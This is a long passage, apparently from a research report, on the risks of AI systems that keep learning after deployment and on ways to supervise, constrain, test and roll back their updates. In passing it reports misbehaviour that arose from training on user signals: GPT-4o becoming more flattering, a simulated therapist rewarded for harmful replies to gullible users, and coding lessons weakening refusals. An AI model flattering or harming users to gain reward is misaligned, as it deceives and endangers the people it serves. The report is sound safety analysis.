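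Much stronger models can also get worse at some tasks while their average score rises. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model attempted the same 900 tasks in academic knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction-following 50 times. A task counted as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of tasks became reliably worse. The researchers chose benchmarks on which the models did neither perfectly nor very badly, so the share in everyday work may be lower.

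A supervisor would have trouble seeing these changes because people at work usually see one answer to each request. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes in total, for better or worse, and comparing a single answer from each version could not establish any of them.

How much an update disrupts work also depends on whether a person or a program uses the output. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored small formatting differences. A program that requires an exact format would fail more often after the update, even though a person reading the answers would hardly notice the change.

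Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, took a method from clinical psychology for deciding whether a patient has really changed and applied it to small open models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points, but the newer version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The losses were largely on questions where users had most reason to trust the model. Excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Llama 3.1 was reliably worse on 56% of those that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Part of this is a statistical effect, since a score near the top has much more room to fall than to rise. But that effect can't explain why Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, despite its higher overall score, while improving in law, economics and psychology.

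An automatic warning could in principle help supervisors by flagging answers that an update has probably broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested such warnings on open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. No signal was best across all tasks, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82 to 85% of the time, provided the researchers already knew that the old version had been right. Without that information, which users rarely have, the figure was 59 to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

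None of these four studies observed users. They show how often trusted answers break, but not how soon people notice or how they adjust.

### How using AI changes the supervisor

Real supervisors change as they use a system, unlike the user in the worked example, who always gets 80 of the 100 difficult cases right and never accepts advice for bad reasons. One risk is automation bias, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as over-trusting an algorithm's output and accepting it without enough critical evaluation.

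Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how much the label "AI" contributes to such trust. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. When the two answers disagreed, participants changed theirs 11% of the time if the other answer came from a person, and 32% of the time if it came from a person but was presented as an AI's. The rate for a real AI was also about 32%. Trust based on a label gives people no reason to become more careful when an update makes the system worse.

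Another risk is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of independent practice. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). Four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months afterwards.

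The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill.

The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after the AI system arrived differed in sex, sedation and reasons for referral. The researchers adjusted for several such differences but could not rule out others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which could strongly affect detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose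 from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the decline. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence on deskilling and treats this study as an early signal.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective Norwegian trial, reports a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar system. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while the system was on,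 but after its removal their results were not clearly better or worse than before, once adjusted for differences between patients.

Both findings could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. That would help a hospital that abandons such a system, but not someone who has to supervise one every day and needs the skill while using it. The two trials also counted different things, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Neither trial involved a system that learned from the doctors.

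### When people and systems learn from each other

In a continually learning product, the person's corrections train the system and the system's output shapes the person's judgment. Glickman and Sharot reproduced most of this loop in an experiment where people judged whether sets of faces were more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it called 65% sad. New participants then worked alongside the network. In their own first judgments, they called 50% of the sets sad before the interaction, an average of 56% during it, and 61% in its last block. The bias did not grow when people took the network's place.

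The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In the extreme case, if labels are assigned at random, with 53% of them "sad", nothing in the faces helps to predict them, so the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time. A network trained on such labels did this. Another network, trained on accurate labels with a bias of the same size, reproduced the 3-point bias without enlarging it. Users' clicks and ratings are also noisy, so a product that learns from them could exaggerate small biases in the same way.

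Such loops can also help. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their own estimates improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm and became biased after they worked with a biased one. The two effects were equally large, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so their own accounts would have been an unreliable guide to the biased algorithm's effect.

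The researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers. A continually learning product would learn from its users' answers, so people and the network would each be learning from the other, a process called co-adaptation. Agreement between them would then no longer be good evidence that they are right.

The more often a person adopts a machine's answers, the more often the two agree, but the less useful their agreement is as a check. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), and when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82). If the person comes to adopt the machine's answer half the time, they agree in 91% of cases, but when they agree they are right only 94% of the time. If the person always adopts it, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 90% of the time,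 no better than the machine alone.

Companies often treat users' acceptance of an assistant's work as a sign of success, as Cursor did when it reported that more of Composer's edits stayed in the codebase. Such a figure can rise because the code has improved, or because programmers have become used to the assistant's style and check its work less. To find out which, someone has to compare the work with a result that neither the assistant nor its users have influenced, such as a laboratory report on removed tissue, a fault that appears later, or the opinion of a reviewer who has not used the assistant.

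### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

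Weekly updates make it much harder to know when to stop or overrule a system, even though the user can still do both. In the worked example, the new model errs on 35 of the 900 cases that the user trusts, or 3.9%. Suppose the 1,000 cases arrive over four weeks and the user checks one in twenty of the trusted ones, about 11 a week. The chance of finding no error in a week is 0.961¹¹, or about 65%, so the user will probably see nothing wrong before the next version arrives. Even a single error would be weak evidence that the new version is worse, since real systems make occasional mistakes in every version.

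A supervisor could meet the duty for a system that changes weekly if the changes were confined to a known part of the work, the provider said which cases had become worse, and reliable results came back within days. Few products meet all three conditions. When they don't, a supervisor can stop the system but cannot maintain an adequate understanding of its limitations. Because Article 14 is a requirement on design, this is first a failure of the system, although in practice people often blame the nearest human. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release must also reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

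### Notices, staged updates, practice and fixed versions

After its unannounced change to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to tell users about even subtle updates. But an accurate notice can still mislead users. In the worked example, "Accuracy has improved by four points" would be true of the new model, but it would encourage users to trust the model just when they should check it more. Cacioli recommends publishing, alongside the average, the share of questions whose results changed in either direction. A supervisor also needs to know which kinds of case the model now handles worse. Any such scheme is harder to use when updates are frequent, since a product with a new checkpoint every five hours would send about 34 notices a week.

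When a system learns by storing notes in memory, the product can show the user each new note. This works well when the note is a plain rule. But harmless coding lessons weakened SE-Agent's refusals, and a user who read those lessons would have had little reason to expect that effect.

Introducing an update in stages gives users time to relearn. The product could run both versions for a while and show users where they differ. In the worked example, the new model gets 35 answers wrong that the old one got right and corrects 75 others, so a user who reviewed those 110 cases would learn almost everything that had changed. However, running two models costs more, and colleagues on different versions may give each other outdated advice. Sheng and Lu tried a cheaper arrangement that sent the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. Of three examples they discuss, only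 one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because going back to the old model also discards correct answers from the new one.

Training can update a supervisor's mental model directly. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a medical review, recommends teaching doctors a system's capabilities, limitations and typical errors. That training is useful only until the errors change. Practice without AI might protect doctors' underlying skill, but the Polish study suggests this may not be enough. After the system was introduced, doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, yet detection in those examinations fell. If AI caused the decline, doctors may also need prompt feedback on what they missed.

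Letting users keep a version fixed protects their mental model best, provided the product also freezes its stored memory. But a fixed version misses later repairs and gradually becomes outdated, and customers may not be able to keep it for long. Xu and Wu note that vendors retire old models on published schedules, after which customers must move to a successor or lose access. Even delaying an update can help, though. In mathematics, 6.0% of tasks became reliably worse between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 15.0% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For users who went straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, only 5.0% of tasks became reliably worse, because many of the changes cancelled out.

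## How can learning be kept within safe limits?

The simplest way to limit learning is to freeze the system for everybody. Keeping a version fixed only for users who want it is a milder form of this. Freezing the system keeps test results valid, but it doesn't adapt as the world changes.

### The case for and against freezing

*Position*, a paper arguing for continual learning in deployed systems, lists four sources of change after release. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes what its users like. Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market or the wear on a machine. Owners revise their goals, and the system encounters situations that were not in its training data. The paper illustrates the problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stops learning after training fails as friction builds up, while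 one that keeps learning continues to perform well.

In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with riders and learns from the results. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft credited the system with millions more rides and over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Before launching it worldwide, the company alternated between the old and new methods in live use to measure the difference.

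Evidence from factories is more mixed. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at older ones still in production. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning, other online learning methods and separate models for each configuration. The figure therefore mainly compares ways of learning and does not measure what Bosch would lose by freezing a model.

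*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that, in nearly all the scenarios it tested, predictions deteriorated rapidly without regular retraining. A simple schedule, such as retraining after every five batches of material, was enough to prevent this. Where conditions stay the same, learning may add nothing. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes an adaptive system for monitoring industrial machines, and found that well-tuned fixed thresholds could match it on moderately complex data when conditions were stable.

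*Position* objects that scheduled retraining produces a sawtooth, in which performance declines, jumps when people retrain the model, and declines again. The average loss depends on how often the developer retrains. If performance falls by two points a month and the developer retrains every six months, the system averages six points below its best. Monthly retraining reduces the average loss to one point. Learning every few hours could recover at most one more point, and it would leave the developer far less time for testing.

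The paper also limits its argument to cases where a trustworthy reward signal remains available after release. It counts click-through rates and accepted suggestions as trustworthy, which is too generous for assistants. Training on such signals led Composer to put off risky edits and helped to make GPT-4o more flattering. *Position* answers the safety objection by saying that a fixed system either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. That is a good reply for a robot with worn joints, but for a chatbot, out-of-date knowledge is often a milder failure than a lost safeguard, and human intervention also gives the developer a chance to test.

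### Retention terms and old examples

A developer who does let the weights change can limit the damage within the training step. One way is regularisation, which adds a penalty called a retention term. In a common version, elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

loss on the new data + λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

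Suppose the loss on the new data is (x − 1)², where x is the distance one weight moves, so the new data alone would move it by one unit. Adding the penalty kx², where k = λF, gives a total loss that is lowest at x = 1/(1 + k). An important weight with k = 9 moves a tenth of a unit, while an unimportant one with k = 0.1 moves about nine tenths.

The same formula has a drawback: if the new lesson needs the important weight, the model learns it only partially. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) makes the general point that penalties on weight changes may slow forgetting but also slow the learning of new concepts. The values of F also depend on the examples used to estimate them. If a developer estimates F from coding tasks alone, weights that support refusals may look unimportant and receive little protection.

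Rehearsal can work with few old examples. *Frozen in Time* (2026) fine-tuned a model trained on many kinds of physical simulation to predict the flow around a cylinder. The model quickly got worse at other problems, such as turbulence and the scattering of sound, and the damage varied more than tenfold between data sets. Mixing in 1% of old data recovered most of the lost performance.

The result does not transfer to every safety problem. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples achieved little because the simulated therapist's reward favoured harmful replies to gullible users, and training kept reinforcing those replies. The physics model, by contrast, had only forgotten its old tasks, and its new task did not reward bad answers on them. Rehearsal and retention terms guard against accidental forgetting, but a developer has to correct a bad reward directly.

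### Projecting updates away from protected directions

A retention term only discourages some changes, whereas projection removes them from the update altogether. An update is a list of changes, one for each weight, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. If the developer knows that moving the weights in a certain direction would damage an ability, the training program can subtract the part of the update that lies in that direction.

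Suppose a model has only two weights, the proposed update is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). The update's component along the protected direction is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The program subtracts 3 × (1, 0) from the update and applies the remainder, (0, 4). The second weight changes as planned, while the first does not change. In this example, the protection shortens the update from length 5 to length 4.

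*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to safety training before release, which can make a model worse at other things because its updates disturb weights that support general abilities. The team took small sets of examples of helpful and truthful answers and calculated which directions of change in the weights would alter the model's errors on them fastest. They removed those directions from every safety update, and recalculated them every few steps as the weights moved.

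Tests of the method used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table gives results, in per cent, for the longest training sequence tested, in which the model first imitates safe answers and then learns from pairs of better and worse ones.

| Model and test | Original model | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
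| Qwen, following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama, resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama, following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama, general knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

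Projection restored nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions and more than half of Llama's. But Llama became somewhat less safe, and its score on another safety test, based on WildChat conversations, fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

Projection raised the average gain over ten tests from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These averages deserve some caution because they use percentage changes from each starting score, so a test with very low scores counts heavily. Without SimpleQA, one of the ten tests, Qwen's average gain would be 48.5% with projection and 47.1% without it, while Llama's would be 28.6% with projection and 31.4% without. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests. In a comparison using only the first stage of training, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, against 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours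 5 minutes for mixing in general examples.

A product that learns after release needs the reverse. The protected directions are those of the safeguards, and the updates come from ordinary work. The mathematics is the same, but Sun and colleagues did not test this use. It may also be harder, because the developer needs examples that represent every safeguard worth keeping.

If the developer protects the wrong direction, the method does harm while appearing to work. In the two-weight example, if the safeguard really depends on (0, 1), the projection has discarded the harmless part of the update and applied all four units of the damaging part. Sun and colleagues' comparisons show a milder form of this error. After ordinary training on preference pairs, Qwen answered 1.57% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Protecting only a direction calculated from helpful answers raised this to 1.94%, while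 protecting one calculated from truthful answers raised it to 3.17%.

Directions also go out of date. When the team calculated them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than without protection. Recalculating them every ten steps raised the score to 2.91%, and every five steps to 3.35%.

Even correct and up-to-date directions give only approximate protection, because the method treats a curved surface as flat. Suppose a safeguard works as long as two weights lie on a circle of radius 1. At each point, the protected direction runs straight out from the centre, so a projected update moves along the tangent. A step of length 0.1 leaves the weights √1.01, or about 1.005, from the centre, which hardly matters. After 100 such steps, each with a freshly calculated direction, the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Sun and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as local. A system that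 updates for years would need some other check on the accumulated error.

### Stable and adaptable parts

Developers can confine learning to one component and keep the rest fixed. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a 2026 paper on robots that stay in service for a long time, lets the robots' skills change but keeps the planner above them fixed. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) applies the same approach to computing infrastructure. A language model with two billion weights translates operators' requests into settings for a controller. Only a small adapter learns, while the main model, the controller and a program that checks the settings stay fixed.

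This arrangement protects the fixed parts, but the adapter can still forget. When the researchers tuned it on successive stages without protection, it ended up doing no better than a method that copied the answer to the most similar training example. The errors were small changes in the text, such as a missing clause, whose effects appeared only when the controller acted on them. Rehearsal almost eliminated the forgetting. A fixed checker can reject an invalid setting, but it will let through a valid setting that the operator did not ask for.

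Training a small adapter can damage the combined system more than training all the model's weights. When Sun and colleagues ran the same safety training with adapters, Qwen's instruction-following score fell to 29.4%, compared with 51.9% when all the weights could change. Llama's score fell to 16.8% with an adapter. However, the developer can still remove the adapter.

Separation reduces transfer between tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, it also takes up more storage and makes answers slightly slower as a developer adds modules for new tasks. They still consider it well suited to fine-tuning, where it can bring forgetting close to zero.

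### Readable memory as a safeguard

The strictest separation leaves every weight alone and keeps what the system learns in plain text, which a supervisor can read, correct or delete.

An AI system can store a useful amount of what it learns as text. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about a company's databases. It uses earlier questions with verified answers to write down definitions, such as how the company calculates a particular measure, and conventions for reporting results. These written lessons raised its accuracy on 146 new questions from 13.7% to 36.3%.

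The quality of the entries mattered a great deal. An automated judge screened proposed lessons, and when the researchers switched it off, the store grew by 19%, from 764 entries to 909. Accuracy on the new questions fell to 19.9%, eliminating almost three quarters of the gain. Readable lessons can also interfere with one another. When the assistant learned from the 146 new questions as well, it answered eight fewer of the 353 earlier ones correctly.

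A supervisor could in principle have found the bad entries by reading all 909, but at half a minute each that would take more than seven and a half hours, and the assistant keeps writing more. Reading entries one at a time also misses their combined effect, as with SE-Agent's coding lessons. Readable memory therefore helps most after something has gone wrong, when an investigator can search for the entries that influenced a particular answer and test the system without them.

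The loss of ability is harder to measure. A definition of quarterly revenue fits into a sentence, but an experienced programmer's feel for a codebase may not, as Patel's saxophone comparison suggests. If weight learning becomes much more effective, a company that limits its product to learning through text may lose customers to one that does not. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post, considers developing the safer forms of continual learning ahead of the riskier ones, but advises great caution because nobody knows which forms will succeed.

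### A simple controller behind a learning one

Run-time assurance limits the consequences if the learner goes wrong, whereas the methods so far try to keep it working properly. A learning controller operates the machine while a separate monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine is about to leave a region that engineers have defined as safe, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly before use because it does not learn. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

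The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the edge of the region, because recovery takes time. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude and is descending at 50 metres per second. The backup controller slows the descent at a steady rate and takes four seconds to level out, during which the aircraft loses 100 metres. If the monitor checks the altitude ten times a second, the aircraft can lose another five metres before the monitor reacts. The monitor must therefore be set to hand over control at least 105 metres above the minimum altitude. At this rate of descent, the learning controller can stay in control above that height, and nobody has to predict what it has learned.

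NASA's flights with a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, are an early example of several of these ideas. The agency's Intelligent Flight Control System project was meant to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. In 2003, a neural network learned the aircraft's aerodynamic behaviour during flight, but the engineers did not connect its output to the controls. In a later version, the network added corrections to a conventional controller's commands and adjusted itself when the aircraft did not respond as a reference model predicted.

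The engineers restricted those corrections with a "floating limiter". A correction could vary freely within a narrow window, and the window could move only slowly. If the correction went too far, the research system switched off and the aircraft's conventional control system took over. The pilot could also switch off the research system. This was looser than the textbook design, since the network's corrections as well as the aircraft's state could trigger the handover, and confidence in the backup came largely from its long flight record.

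For the main test, the engineers simulated damage by locking one of the aircraft's stabilators, the movable surfaces of its horizontal tail. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with the network's adaptation on and off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, its movement nose up or nose down. But the pilots also experienced a tendency towards oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them larger. The limiter could contain sudden or extreme corrections from the network, but it could not ensure that the aircraft was pleasant or easy to fly.

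### Why assistants have no agreed safe region

This method suits aircraft because a few measurable quantities, such as speed, altitude and the angle of the wings to the airflow, describe most of what could go wrong in the next few seconds. Engineers know many of the limits from physics and structural tests, and they can calculate whether the backup will recover the aircraft from a given state.

Nobody can describe the state of a general-purpose assistant in this way. Whether an email is harmful depends on who receives it, whether its contents are true and what the sender promised last week. Two replies with almost identical wording can differ in whether they reveal a patient's diagnosis. People also disagree about where the boundary should lie, for instance about how much medical advice an assistant should give. A monitor for such cases has to interpret language, so it probably has to be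 a large neural network itself, which engineers cannot verify as they would a simple rule.

Choosing a backup for an assistant is also difficult, because stopping or refusing is not always safe. A coding assistant that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and refusing to help someone with a gunshot wound is unsafe too. Lyft's matching algorithm is closer to the aircraft, because the company can measure waiting times and return to an earlier method within minutes. *Position* recommends that developers keep such fallback policies ready in case a learning system behaves unexpectedly.

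Some parts of an assistant's work have clear boundaries. A company can let a coding assistant change files in only one folder, cap its spending at $50 a day and give it a read-only copy of the customer database. A short program can enforce these rules no matter what the assistant has learned. The rules limit what the assistant can do, but they don't ensure that its advice is good, and they hold only while the assistant cannot change the program that enforces them.

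A handover also does not change the learner. If the monitor gives control back an hour later, the same weights or notes may lead the learner to the same safety limit again.

### Bounding updates and pausing learning

Many training methods limit how much a single update can change behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares an action's probability before and after an update. The industrial monitoring system in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* uses a typical PPO setting of 0.2. At this setting, raising an action's probability by more than 20% of its earlier value brings no additional benefit in training.

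However, each update starts from the probability left by the last one, so limiting each update does not limit the total change. Suppose an agent skips a safety check 1% of the time, and each update raises that probability by the full 20% allowed. After ten updates it skips the check 6.2% of the time (1.2¹⁰ = 6.19), and after twenty, 38%. To limit the total change, the developer has to measure every version against the original release. Some methods add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, but Sun and colleagues call this a soft constraint because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

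A limit on changes in behaviour, such as a maximum change in the answers to a fixed set of sensitive questions, is more meaningful than a limit on how far the weights move, although it covers only the questions in the set. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) looked for an early warning that fine-tuning was about to cause catastrophic forgetting. It measured weight movement in several ways and found no noticeable difference between training runs with severe forgetting and those without. Forgetting also began early, so shorter training would not have prevented it.

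A developer can also pause learning while the system stays in use. This makes sense when a reward signal stops working, when an unusual event fills the data with atypical cases, or when supervisors need time to catch up. Pausing preserves the system's current state, whether good or bad. In one test of the industrial monitoring system, its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, peaked at 0.968 in the first round and was 0.952 in the next two, when the system held its thresholds fixed. The difference is small, but it shows why a developer may want to return to an earlier state instead of keeping the latest one.

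### Rollback and what it cannot undo

Rollback returns a system to a checkpoint or memory state from before the problem. Keeping old versions of a shared model takes little storage. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes, so the 67 checkpoints of a two-week period would need about 9.4 terabytes. But if an agent's behaviour changed because of its notes, saved tools or instructions, restoring only the weights leaves the cause in place. A newer memory may also refer to tools that the older version lacks, so the developer has to save all the parts together.

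When a system has declined gradually, there is no obvious checkpoint to restore. If a bad behaviour goes unnoticed for nearly three weeks, rolling back to before it began also discards everything useful the system learned in that time, for every user of a shared model. The developer can try to retrain on the good examples from that period, but has to identify the bad ones first. If the reward or the users' incentives stay the same, the system may learn the behaviour again.

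Stored memory allows more selective repair, because a supervisor can delete one note and keep the rest. But that note may already have influenced other notes. A process that tidies memory, such as Anthropic's "dreaming", could merge a false lesson into a general summary before anyone notices. Deleting the original note would then do little good unless the system had recorded which entries contributed to which.

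Rolling back software does not undo its effects on people. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did not reverse what a user had already done with the model's encouragement. A rollback can also disrupt a team that supervises an AI system, much as an incompatible update does. A programmer who has just learned which errors the new version of an assistant makes has to relearn those of the old one.

Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the system. An email stays sent, and a leaked password remains compromised until its owner changes it. Other agents may have copied a bad note into their own memories, and a developer may have trained another model on conversations with the faulty version. Developers can reduce this problem by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. For example, files that an assistant deletes can stay in a holding folder for a month, and large refunds can wait a day before payment.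 These delays slow the work slightly, and they help only if somebody discovers the fault before the delay ends.

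## How can a harmful update be caught before or after it goes live?

A developer can test an update before it replaces the current version, and can watch the system afterwards for harm the test missed. Cursor does both with Composer. Statisticians in medicine and industry developed much of the theory behind both methods, and it gives a fair idea of how much evidence a safe decision needs.

### An acceptance test for one update

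Suppose the current version of a coding assistant completes 70% of tasks correctly, and a new version completes 75% of a test sample. The new version may be better, or the sample may have contained easy tasks. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a rule for such decisions in reinforcement learning. The developer chooses a minimum level of performance and an acceptable chance of error. The algorithm proposes a new version only if a lower confidence bound on its performance, calculated for that chance of error, reaches the minimum.

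A lower confidence bound is a figure that lies below the true average with a chosen level of confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one for scores between 0 and 1:

lower bound = average score − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent test cases. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With 1,000 cases, the developer subtracts 0.039 from the average of 0.75 and gets a bound of 0.711, which beats the baseline of 0.70, so the update goes live. With 400 cases, the developer subtracts 0.061 and gets 0.689. The average is the same, but the old version stays.

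A failed test doesn't show that an update is bad, because the test may have had too few cases. If each task is scored right or wrong and the new version's true success rate is 75%, it has about an 80% chance of passing with 1,000 cases but only about a 30% chance with 400. Smaller improvements require many more cases, and a sample average one point above the baseline needs about 15,000 to pass.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it doesn't account for how much the scores vary. Thomas and colleagues compared three other bounds on simulated data, allowing each an error rate of 5%. The strictest made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it required more evidence than necessary. A bound based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, had an error rate close to 5%, but it can exceed that limit on other kinds of data.

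The example also treats the baseline of 0.70 as exact, but in practice the current version's score is an estimate too. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the same kind of test for driving software and compares the candidate's lower bound with the current version's estimated performance. If the current version happens to score badly on the test data, a slightly worse candidate could pass. A developer can avoid this by running both versions on the same cases and bounding the difference between their scores. That difference can range from −1 to 1, so Hoeffding's bound needs about 2,400 cases to confirm an observed five-point lead, compared with 600 when the baseline is exact.

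Thomas and colleagues can also use records of the old version to estimate how a new one would perform before anybody uses it. If the old version edited a file in 50% of situations of a given kind and the new one would do so in 80%, each recorded result of an edit counts 1.6 times (80/50). This is practical for a single choice, such as whether to show a suggestion. In a task with ten such choices, the weights multiply, and one record can count 110 times (1.6¹⁰). The estimate is still correct on average, but it depends mostly on a few records, so long agent tasks usually need a new trial.

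The test must also use data that was not used in the search for a better version. A developer who tests two candidates on the same cases and adopts whichever passes can double the chance of a mistake. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate, then test it once on the rest.

Even a perfect test can catch a decline only in what its score measures. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on the measures OpenAI used, and including more users in the A/B test would only have made the company more confident in the update. A developer who cares about refusals or privacy needs to score each separately and set a limit on how far each score may fall.

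### Why a series of updates is harder

Developers often accept an update that is slightly worse on one measure because it is better on another. If the developer allows a loss of one point each time and compares every update with the version before it, ten updates can each correctly pass the test and still lower the score by ten points in total.

A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a harmful update. If twenty harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) stated that the chance of accepting a bad version over any number of rounds was at most 2δ, where δ is the error rate allowed in each test. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches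 100% after twenty rounds and so guarantees nothing.

A developer can make each test stricter. Keeping the total risk at 5% over the 67 checkpoints that a five-hour cycle produces in two weeks requires an error rate of at most 0.075% per test. Confirming an observed five-point lead over an exact baseline then takes about 1,440 cases instead of 600. Collecting that many is practical if each case is a click on a suggestion, since Cursor's autocomplete model handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, but expensive if a security expert has to judge each one. The guarantee covers only those two weeks, so a developer who wants one that lasts for years has to keep tightening the test.

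Systems that learn separately for each user rarely produce enough cases to detect a harmful update. A programmer who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would need 30 working days to produce 600 cases, and the assistant would keep learning in the meantime.

### Bio-creep and six approval rules

Some drug trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can decline a little at a time, which medical statisticians call "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen to diagnostic software, where updates are much easier and faster to make than new drugs.

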